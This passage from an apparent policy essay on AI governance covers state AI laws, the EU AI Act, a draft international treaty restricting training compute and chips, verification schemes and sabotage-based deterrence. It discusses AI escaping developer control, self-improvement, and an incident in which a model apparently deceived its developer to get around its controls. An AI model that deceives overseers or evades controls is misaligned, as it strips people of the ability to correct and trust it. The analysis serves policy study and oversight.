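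Goertzel suggested that the real disagreement was about speed. Hibbard expected years or decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and an intelligence explosion, which would give a frightened public time to act. He accepted that regulation would come too late if the explosion was sudden, the case that worried Yudkowsky. He did not want regulation yet, because he thought it would do more harm than good while researchers were still running many experiments and nobody was close to real intelligence.

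### How their predictions have fared

Hibbard correctly predicted who would own the most powerful systems and roughly what the computers would cost. His guess that serious regulation was decades away was also good, since California passed its first law on the most advanced AI models 22 years later. But he expected politicians to be as unwilling to allow unregulated AI as unregulated nuclear power, and the laws they have passed so far are much weaker than the rules for reactors. He also hoped that non-democratic governments would keep disappearing and leave cooperating democracies in the lead, but several leading developers are now Chinese.

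Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that legislators would require something like Asimov's laws. California and New York instead told companies to publish safety plans and keep to them, without setting any design rules. This may still support his reasoning, because legislators who could not say which designs were safe had little else to require. His trust in the best researchers looks less justified, since many of them take the danger seriously but their companies are going ahead anyway.

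His most accurate prediction was that enough computing power would let people build AI by brute force, without understanding it. Developers now train models whose inner workings they can only partly explain. That weakens his own case against regulation, because the leading project need not be the one that understands AI best. He eventually changed his mind about governments, and in March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by states.

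### Whether rules leave the careless ahead

The most common objection to regulation is that it slows only those who obey it. Hibbard replied that a secret project would also be slowed, because it would have to hide its computers, staff and network traffic, and that in an open society someone would probably expose it. Projects that cooperated would have the resources of large companies and government agencies. He added that the United States, whose defence budget alone was then $400 billion a year, might even build a safe AI itself.

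The objection that regulation could let a careless company overtake a careful one depends on how much the rules slow the careful company and how close its rival is. Suppose the careful company would finish in twelve months and the careless one in fifteen. A rule that cuts the careful company's speed by a tenth delays it to a little over thirteen months, and it still finishes first. A rule that cuts its speed by three-tenths delays it to about seventeen months, and the careless company finishes first. So the objection is weak against a duty to write reports but much stronger against a duty to prove safety, unless the regulator can stop the careless company as well.

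A ban makes the same problem worse. Yudkowsky feared that it would leave the lead to a fringe group or a rogue state, while computers kept improving until a lone hacker could build an AI in a basement. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a similar argument that outlawing a technology only moves it to other countries. They also examine the usual examples of societies giving up a technology. Japan renounced firearms in the 1600s but fought in the Second World War, and China renounced seafaring in the 1400s but now has a navy. Western countries could abandon the pesticide DDT because it had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably has none. They found no case of a society permanently giving up a technology with as many uses as AGI.

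A temporary ban could still be enough, though. If a safety problem takes twenty years to solve, the ban could be much shorter than Japan's. A lone hacker is also still some way from being able to build such a system in a basement. California's law covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A chip that sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 8,000 years for that, so finishing within a year would take about 8,000 of them. Better chips and training methods reduce the number of chips needed, so a ban would get harder to enforce each year. One writer in the survey, Gwern Branwen, suggested regulating the few expensive factories that make advanced chips. Another, Anthony Berglas, had wanted to outlaw more powerful processors but later decided that this could not work.

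Even a rule that applies to every developer may achieve little if developers resent it. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that those who think the danger is exaggerated will follow the letter of the law and ignore its purpose. A regulator would therefore still need to persuade developers to take the danger seriously.

### Whether a warning starts a race

Governments need to hear about the dangers of AI before they will regulate it, but hearing about them may tempt governments to build it themselves. In an online discussion in 2010, one participant advised against asking powerful people for rules on AI, because the more they heard about it, the more they would feel they had to build one. Another answered that the US government, or at least the National Security Agency, surely knew about it already. The first agreed, but said the important question was how leaders would react to further publicity.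 They might negotiate with the enemy, or they might add "a trillion or two" to the agency's budget. Sotala and Yampolskiy also worry that limits in one country could encourage others to hurry, since the first to develop AGI might gain an immense economic and military advantage.

Warning people that AI will be powerful gives them a reason to own it if they think it will do whatever its owner wants, but not if they think nobody can control it. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in his reply to Hibbard, writing that people who believe AIs simply obey orders will think the big issue is who gives the orders. Hibbard's own warning, that AI would completely change who holds power, was the kind that makes owning it tempting. A speaker could stress the loss of control instead, but listeners may accept that AI is powerful and doubt that it is uncontrollable. Chalmers's audience at West Point took the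 danger seriously and still expected the United States to go ahead.

This was a fair reason for keeping quiet in 2010, when few officials had thought about AGI, but it is a poor one now that AI companies themselves tell governments and investors how powerful their systems will be. Another warning adds little to the temptation, while silence would leave officials with only the companies' account.

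### Review boards and research money

Most of the early proposals in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey fall well short of a ban. Yampolskiy and a co-author wanted review boards like those that check university experiments on people. A board that found a project to be AGI research could supervise it, limit its funding or, at the extreme, forbid it. The judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board to review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. Another writer proposed a treaty that would require states to regulate a line of research once a body of experts agreed that it was worrying enough.

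All these boards would have to be able to recognise AGI research. Goertzel and a co-author argued that no clear line separates AGI from ordinary AI, and that attempts to draw one had failed. They thought a speculative danger was unlikely to make governments restrict something so vague and so profitable. Legislators have since avoided the problem of definition by counting the operations used in training, which is easy to do but doesn't directly measure how dangerous a model is.

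The other proposed tool was funding. The legal scholar John McGinnis wanted the government to leave AGI unregulated and pay for research on making it safe. To make AGI as safe as possible, Legg proposed a fund that would, like a venture capitalist, back promising teams and drop any that made no significant progress. Conditions on funding affect only people who need the money, so they might have influenced the small groups of 2010 but would hardly matter to a company that spends billions of dollars of its own.

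The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a principle that a board or a fund could apply. But it is often hard to tell whether a technology is dangerous or protective. Work on AGI could be dangerous because nobody yet knew how to make it safe, but it could also be safer to do the work early, while slow computers kept progress gradual. Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation in general, mainly because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not know which kind of regulation would work best.

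### An AI that polices other AIs

If human regulators are too slow or too easy to deceive, a machine might regulate AI instead. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to surveillance systems worldwide and control of a huge number of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. In the meantime, people could work out what kind of superintelligence they wanted. He argued that nobody can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that people will be less and less able to keep watch. A later academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold back superintelligence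 forever.

The online discussion of 2010 had begun with a more modest proposal for a "shield AI" that would keep the world roughly as it was and destroy any AI that was growing too powerful too quickly. Fixed limits on thousands of kinds of resources would stop the shield from taking too much. The proposal's author worried that the shield might work so well that people could not remove it once they had a better replacement.

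Goertzel conceded that an AI nanny would require a world government: "OK, yes it would … sort of." The leading governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do, or one party would have to install the system without asking anyone else.

The technical objection is harder to answer. According to *Nanny AI*, a short encyclopedia entry, Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon argued that making such a system safe would mean solving most of the problems of making a Friendly AI. Goertzel thought it would be much easier, because the nanny would not rewrite itself and so would not have to preserve its goals through the changes. That removes one difficulty, but its makers would still have to specify its goals correctly at the start, and the machine would be smarter than they are and determined to keep those goals. Goertzel wanted it to listen to people who thought it had misunderstood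 its goals, but he admitted that it might misunderstand that instruction too. Anyone who knew how to build this machine safely would already have solved much of the problem it was meant to give people time to solve.

### What the laws require

The laws enacted so far are far more modest. California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and a less strict one, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first such law in the United States. New York enacted the RAISE Act in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close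 to California's law.

The California and New York laws are nearly identical in places (the full texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and on the New York State Senate's website). A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it will respond. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires a developer to get safety approval before training or releasing a model, so neither adopts Hibbard's burden of proof.

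The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that California relies largely on publication, while the EU requires similar disclosures directly to regulators. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

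| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for fines |
| Training operations that bring a model under the law | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁶ | over 10²⁵ |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
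| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more |

In both states, the heaviest duties and these fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

### Whether the laws reach AI research inside a company

A company could run an intelligence explosion on models that it never sold, so a law that applied only to products would not cover it. Both American laws cover internal use to some extent. A company's framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that a model will evade oversight. Companies must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company may choose a different reasonable schedule, while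 in New York the regulator must agree to it. Both states exempt these summaries from public disclosure.

However, the definitions leave a large gap. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Speeding up AI research is not on the list. A company that handed its research over to AI would have to assess the chance of a model escaping control, but the law does not require it to report how much of the research it had automated or how quickly its models were improving.

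Many warning signs would also fall outside the duty to report incidents. Most categories of reportable incident require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI apparently hurt nobody. An event like that counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A regulator would most want to hear about this kind of incident, since the next one might be worse.

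The EU Act covers models that a company puts on the European market. It exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble exempts some purely internal uses. The code of practice lists loss of control among the risks that companies must assess, but a developer that automated its research with a model it never sold could argue that the Act did not apply.

### Penalties, and the attempt to override the states

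Legislators weakened both American laws before they took effect. Amendments to California's SB 53 cut the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed protection for contractors who report dangers, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. An earlier Assembly analysis describes a version with annual outside audits from 2030, which the final law lacks. New York's highest fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A large developer that fails to file its required disclosure statement in New York faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

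A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A $1 million fine would not stop it if it thought reaching recursive self-improvement first would be worth a fortune. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion, which is enough to affect its plans if it believes the European Commission would impose the fine.

Another problem with fining companies for breaking their own frameworks is that it encourages them to write vague ones. A company that promises only to "consider" automated research can hardly break its promise, so it runs less risk of a fine than one that sets a clear threshold. Under SB 53, doubts like METR's about Anthropic's threshold could end in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise the next company not to set one. New York tries to limit this problem by requiring companies to describe their procedures "in detail", and its regulator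 can make further rules.

Supporters can reply that these laws help mainly by giving the state information. Companies may not retaliate against employees who assess serious risks and report them to the authorities. False statements about catastrophic risk are now illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. California must also review its definitions every year from 2027. After several years of reports, a state will be better able to write stricter rules. That would have suited Hibbard, who wanted serious regulation to begin when machines began to show real intelligence. But the reports will be less useful if an intelligence explosion happens before the stricter rules are in place.

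The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* identifies Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding as the order's main tools. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York amended the RAISE Act three months later. But a court could strike the laws down or Congress could override them, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

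Companies reasonably object to following fifty different state laws, and a federal law with the same or stronger duties would solve that problem. A federal law that overrode the state laws without replacing them would leave American developers bound only by their own promises and whatever the EU could enforce. No national law would bind a foreign state's secret project.

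## The case for inspection under an agreement between states

An agreement between states could bind developers that no single country's law reaches. Supporters of such an agreement model it on nuclear arms control, and much of the debate is about how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Some who expected competition between countries to defeat any rules on AI pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked how the two cases differ. His 2011 outline with Stuart Armstrong lists the main differences. Some give states more reason to sign a treaty than they had in the nuclear case, and others make a treaty harder to keep.

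A lead in AI may be worth much more than a lead in nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman and Armstrong argue that with gaps like these, the winner of a race to an intelligence explosion could get far enough ahead to safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals. If the explosion sped up research a hundredfold, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress. This gives states that expect to win a strong reason to race, and those that might lose a strong reason to want a treaty.

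Accidents also matter more with self-improving AI than with nuclear weapons. A bomb is dangerous mainly when someone uses it, but a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe while its makers are still developing it. The Manhattan Project's scientists asked whether a test might set the atmosphere on fire, but their calculations suggested that it was extremely improbable. Leaders therefore never had to decide whether to accept a serious risk to everyone in order to get a decisive weapon, and there is little historical evidence of what they would decide. In a race, the state that is most optimistic about the risk is the most likely to lead.

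Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable, and nuclear powers protect their allies, so most states can live with one more nuclear power. Nothing similar would protect them from another country's intelligence explosion. But AI is also much more useful than a bomb. Each advance brings economic and medical benefits, and a government would have to give up some of them to avoid a danger that seems distant. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of a risk in the near future. They also expected hidden work to be hard to find and punishment after the fact to be useless.

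They suggested that early AI systems might help by giving some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe. Those powers could then enforce safety rules on everyone and take the next steps slowly, though this would be closer to domination than to a treaty. Shulman has also suggested using machines as inspectors that could look at everything but report only violations, which would protect state secrets. But both sides would have to trust the machine, and the treaty is meant to give them time to work out how to build an AI that people can trust.

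Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to cooperate. One obstacle was the difficulty of finding hidden work. This has since become easier, because the leading models now need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with preparation, checking this kind of development need be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already overcome. But hidden work could become harder to find again. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if dangerous AI comes to need less compute, more groups will be able to break an agreement. They call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

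### Early calls for cooperation

Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, expected governments to take AI development away from companies once they understood its military importance. Safety would then depend largely on relations between governments. Hostile states would take more risks and be more likely to build AI as a weapon. Tomasik recommended better verification, stronger international institutions and research into what causes arms races, and thought a world government might be the best hope in the long run. Companies still lead the field, so an agreement between states would also have to bind firms.

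Tomasik also reported the case against his own proposal. The arms control scholar Ted Greenwood wrote in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technical advance that the United States both wanted and was able to make. He later considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it banned one use of a known technology and did not stop development. Greenwood's point is a serious objection to any plan to halt AI research. It has less force if leaders come to believe they could not control the result, because they would then no longer want the advance.

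Armstrong, Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later published a mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Surprisingly, more information can too, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to take more risks. If the model is right, monitoring without limits could make a race worse, so inspectors should report whether a state is keeping its promises without revealing how advanced its systems are.

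In January 2014 the writer James Barrat called for "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations" for AI, according to Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*. That agency's inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The organization Barrat proposed would bring AI developers together to share ideas about security. This is closer to diplomacy than to inspection, since the companies would be partners and would have made no promises to check.

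### What the 2025 draft agreement would ban

Yudkowsky once opposed campaigns to stop AI, but MIRI, his institute, has since written a detailed plan for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents the plan as a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. It defines superintelligence as AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It proposes halting progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, and keeping the halt in place until researchers have a record of solving safety problems over several years, which could take decades to achieve.

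The draft agreement limits the number of operations that a developer may use to train a model. This is a substitute for limiting what the model can do, which nobody can reliably predict before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report with all code and data, approved methods only, written consent from US and Chinese inspectors |
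| Over 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Over 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The ban covers training that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the scale at which California's law requires reports. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using these models, partly because many are free to download and nobody could recall them, but the limit on further training would prevent developers from improving them much.

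To enforce the limits, states would have to control the chips. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A small group could therefore do some unmonitored training, but a banned run would be impractically slow. Governments would update their lists of clusters at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction.

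Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be difficult. Each country would have to do much of the searching with police and tax-style powers, using sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with technicians. New chips are easier to track because the supply chain is narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced machines for printing them. China's own chip industry is a growing exception to this.

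Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They could also slow down the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, the facility would have to switch off its chips.

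These measures are designed mainly to catch training, and Scher and colleagues admit that checking how a finished model is used is much harder. This seemed tolerable in August 2025, because they did not think existing models could do much to advance AI research. That assumption looks much weaker now that OpenAI's agents finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff give them. If the treaty began today, developers could keep those agents, and inspectors would have to distinguish an agent designing a better training method from one writing ordinary software.

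### Why the draft also restricts research

Limits on chips would not work for long if researchers kept finding ways to use fewer of them. The operations needed to reach a given level of ability have been falling by about two-thirds a year. After four years at that rate, a developer could match a training run of 10²⁴ operations with about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in about nine days. A sudden breakthrough would be worse because inspectors might have no warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

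The draft therefore restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose AI, on training spread over many sites, and on designing or making better AI chips. An international office would classify this work as either "controlled", which states would have to monitor, or "banned", which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

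Investigators would look for violations by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. Even so, investigators could hardly interview all of them regularly, and many of these researchers would resent losing their field.

### Who would inspect, and what would happen to violators

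The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. The council would appoint the head of a technical body that would coordinate inspections and adjust the rules, and either country could veto the body's decisions. Before a monitored training run began, inspectors from both countries would have to be in the building and agree to it in writing.

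This arrangement lets each power see directly what the other is doing, which is probably worth more to them than the word of a neutral official. But the council must approve challenge inspections, which are visits to a site because somebody suspects a violation, and it normally decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other country would still have its own satellites and spies, whose work the draft supports.

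Taiwan would need a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as an existing solution. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

States that refused to join could buy AI chips or chip-making machines from members only with special permission. Members might also stop them from renting chips over the internet. If a state or company still worked towards superintelligence, members would first try diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the project. Chips would be easier to disable if they were concentrated in known facilities. The commentary compares the creation of even one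 superintelligence by an outsider to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". A state that continued despite sanctions would face much the same threat as under a policy of deterrence, though members would have tried inspection and diplomacy first.

### Whether rivals would cheat

The most common objection is that only one side would obey the treaty. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI agreements because it intends to break them. They expect American courts to make American companies comply, and the Chinese Communist Party to ensure that Chinese companies do not. They also argue that a treaty would slow the leader while the follower caught up, and that inspectors have nothing to count because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

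They would rather have the United States deny its rivals chips, chip-making tools and expertise. But this proposal weakens their claim that AI offers nothing to inspect, because governments that can trace chips well enough to keep them from China can probably trace them well enough to list them. If smuggling makes the lists unreliable, it will also defeat much of the embargo. Their worry about the leader is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead, and an American government that thought it could control superintelligence might not want to do that.

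Supporters say that verification exists because the parties do not trust each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will spend billions of dollars on cheating, and aims to make a banned training run take more than a hundred times as long, so that a three-month run would take over 25 years. How well inspections have detected cheating in other fields is a separate question, and so is what governments do when they find it. In Dodge and Hochberg's own example, Germany's rearmament after the First World War, the other powers knew that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles but failed to act.

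*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls for both verification and enforcement. Whether a state needs the threat of enforcement to hold back depends on whether it values racing alone more than joint restraint. Suppose it values joint restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both sides at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. It will hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same, so good inspections might be enough. But if it values racing alone at 4, racing is worth 1 more than holding back whatever the rival does. Inspections alone will not persuade it to hold back, because it must also expect a penalty for racing worth more than 1. Which case applies to the United States and China depends largely on how dangerous their leaders think superintelligence is.

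States also fear that inspectors will learn too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare. Their answer was that inspections thorough enough to prove a state's compliance may also expose its military secrets, so the state may prefer an arms race. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that this makes a treaty on AI in general unlikely, but that states might accept the exposure in a treaty limited to superintelligence because the benefit would be so large.

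States that want the same treaty can fail to agree on how to check it. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal, partly because these were hard to detect. An AI treaty might similarly begin with the largest data centres and leave smaller clusters for later, although Scher and colleagues warn that a gradual start would give states more time to hide chips.

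### What people would give up

A long halt would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, including medicines that might have saved lives. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build systems for particular purposes. They also argue that nobody would accept even a 10% chance of human extinction from any other technology. Their reply is less persuasive to readers who think the risk is much lower, say one in ten thousand, because the lost medicines then matter more by comparison.

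The agreement would also give two governments power over most of the world's computing and a list of the people able to do AI research. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse this. They think the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence built by a private company and might be impossible to remove. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and joint control by several countries. These protections are sensible in a democracy, but the draft makes China one of the two states in charge, and Chinese citizens have few ways to limit what their government does with such a list.

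Deciding which research to ban may be the hardest part. Scher and colleagues say that their definition of AI may be too broad and should not cover spellcheckers. In the United States, nuclear information can be secret by law even when a private person works it out independently, and whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. A ban on publishing training methods would raise the same constitutional question. For larger training runs, the draft agreement avoids some of the difficulty by listing allowed methods, so inspectors need not recognise every dangerous one. This resembles Hibbard's idea of putting the burden of proof on designers.

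The approved list covers only methods that change a model's parameters. An agent that improves another agent's instructions and tools, as Weco's did in 2026, may not change any parameters. The technical body could extend the rules to such work, but it would then have to regulate much ordinary programming.

### Smaller steps towards an agreement

Scher and colleagues recognise that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still calls for a lasting, global and enforceable halt, but a statement quoted in the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks only that the US government help create an option to buy time. A government could support that without deciding on a halt. It would mean doing some of the work that *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* recommends, such as developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and starting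 a partial inspection system whose gaps states could quickly close.

Preparation matters because negotiations are slow. Goertzel and a co-author expected governments to act only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that made the possibility of AGI obvious to everyone. They thought full AGI might then arrive before diplomats could finish a treaty. If inspectors had already tested their methods, governments would at least not have to start from nothing. But an option to stop is useful only if someone is willing to use it, and the longer governments wait, the more chips inspectors will have to find.

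Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI and commented on the MIRI draft, has proposed a verified deal between the United States and China. Two countries can agree more easily than two hundred, and nearly all the leading developers are in these two. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if the rest of the world did not join, the closest developer elsewhere would catch up within a couple of years. That might be long enough to bring other countries in, especially if the two powers controlled the supply of chips.

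Britain has asked for a broader and looser agreement. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, in which Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20, which includes the United States and China, in 2027 and plans to use that position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A state could accept all of these and go on training larger models, but the compact could still be useful if the independent checks gave inspectors from different countries some practice at working together.

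### Informal talks between American and Chinese experts

Some experts already do a version of the envoy's job between countries, in what diplomats call "track two" talks. The participants do not represent their governments, so they can discuss ideas without committing anyone to them. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a series of these talks on AI and security in 2019. Since 2023, leading computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, have also met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

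At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, these scientists agreed on several "red lines" for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Scientists from rival countries thus agreed that uncontrolled self-improvement is dangerous, a point that an envoy in 2005 would have struggled to get a single company to accept. But a company that approves each step can hand most of its research to AI without crossing this red line, and the scientists had no power to inspect anyone.

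In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts had been discussing military AI for five years by then, which may have made the agreement easier to reach. But officials from the two countries had also met on AI that May, and neither leader had to give up anything he wanted. A promise not to build a more capable system than the other side's would be much harder to make.

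Informal talks may be most useful for working out the details on which a treaty could fail, such as how many inspections each side would allow, which chips to count and what an inspector may see. Engineers from both countries could test a method of checking chips on a cluster that contains no secrets, then advise their own governments on whether it works. This would give the governments fewer technical reasons to refuse a treaty, though it would not show that either would keep its word.

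## The case for deterrence by threat of sabotage

Supporters of deterrence think a government that believed superintelligence was within reach would stop if it expected a rival to wreck the project. They doubt it would stop because it had promised to, or because inspectors had caught it cheating. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing a halt should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He wanted this threat to back up a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for such threats even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data.

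They call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power deters attacks by threatening to retaliate afterwards, but under MAIM a state would act before its rival could finish the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

For the threat to work, a state has to notice that a rival is making a bid for dominance and decide that it cannot tolerate the result. It also needs to be able to damage the project without unacceptable consequences for itself. Finally, it has to make all this known, so that the rival gives up before anyone attacks. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang urge the United States to state its position on such projects in advance.

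Hendrycks and colleagues expect powerful states to deter each other with threats of sabotage whatever anyone advises. They also want governments to make these threats more orderly by discussing what would provoke an attack, using mild measures first, and letting each other check data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They think fear of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspections.

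### Why a state might refuse to let a rival finish

Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to dominance is AI research that runs without people. China can tolerate being a few months behind while research moves at its present speed. Once AI did the research, a lead of a few months could amount to decades of progress at today's speed, as in Shulman and Armstrong's example, and the leader might find a way to disarm its rivals. A promise to use this power peacefully would not reassure the rivals, because nobody could enforce it. Even the leader's allies would have reason to object, since an AI that escaped control would threaten them too.

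Some scholars doubt that winning the race would bring so large an advantage. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even an AGI could not plan a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, because nobody could rehearse the strike and the defender could use decoys. If Fearon is right, China could survive the United States winning the race and has less reason to risk a war to prevent it. But nuclear weapons deter governments, so they would not protect China from an American AI that nobody controlled.

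Another contributor, Karl Mueller, thinks that what leaders believe about AGI will matter more than what it can do. He suggests that China might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy their work and make better use of it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have some experience of it. They also quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so he seems to believe that winning the race matters, though he concluded that the United States would stay ahead.

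### Where to draw the line

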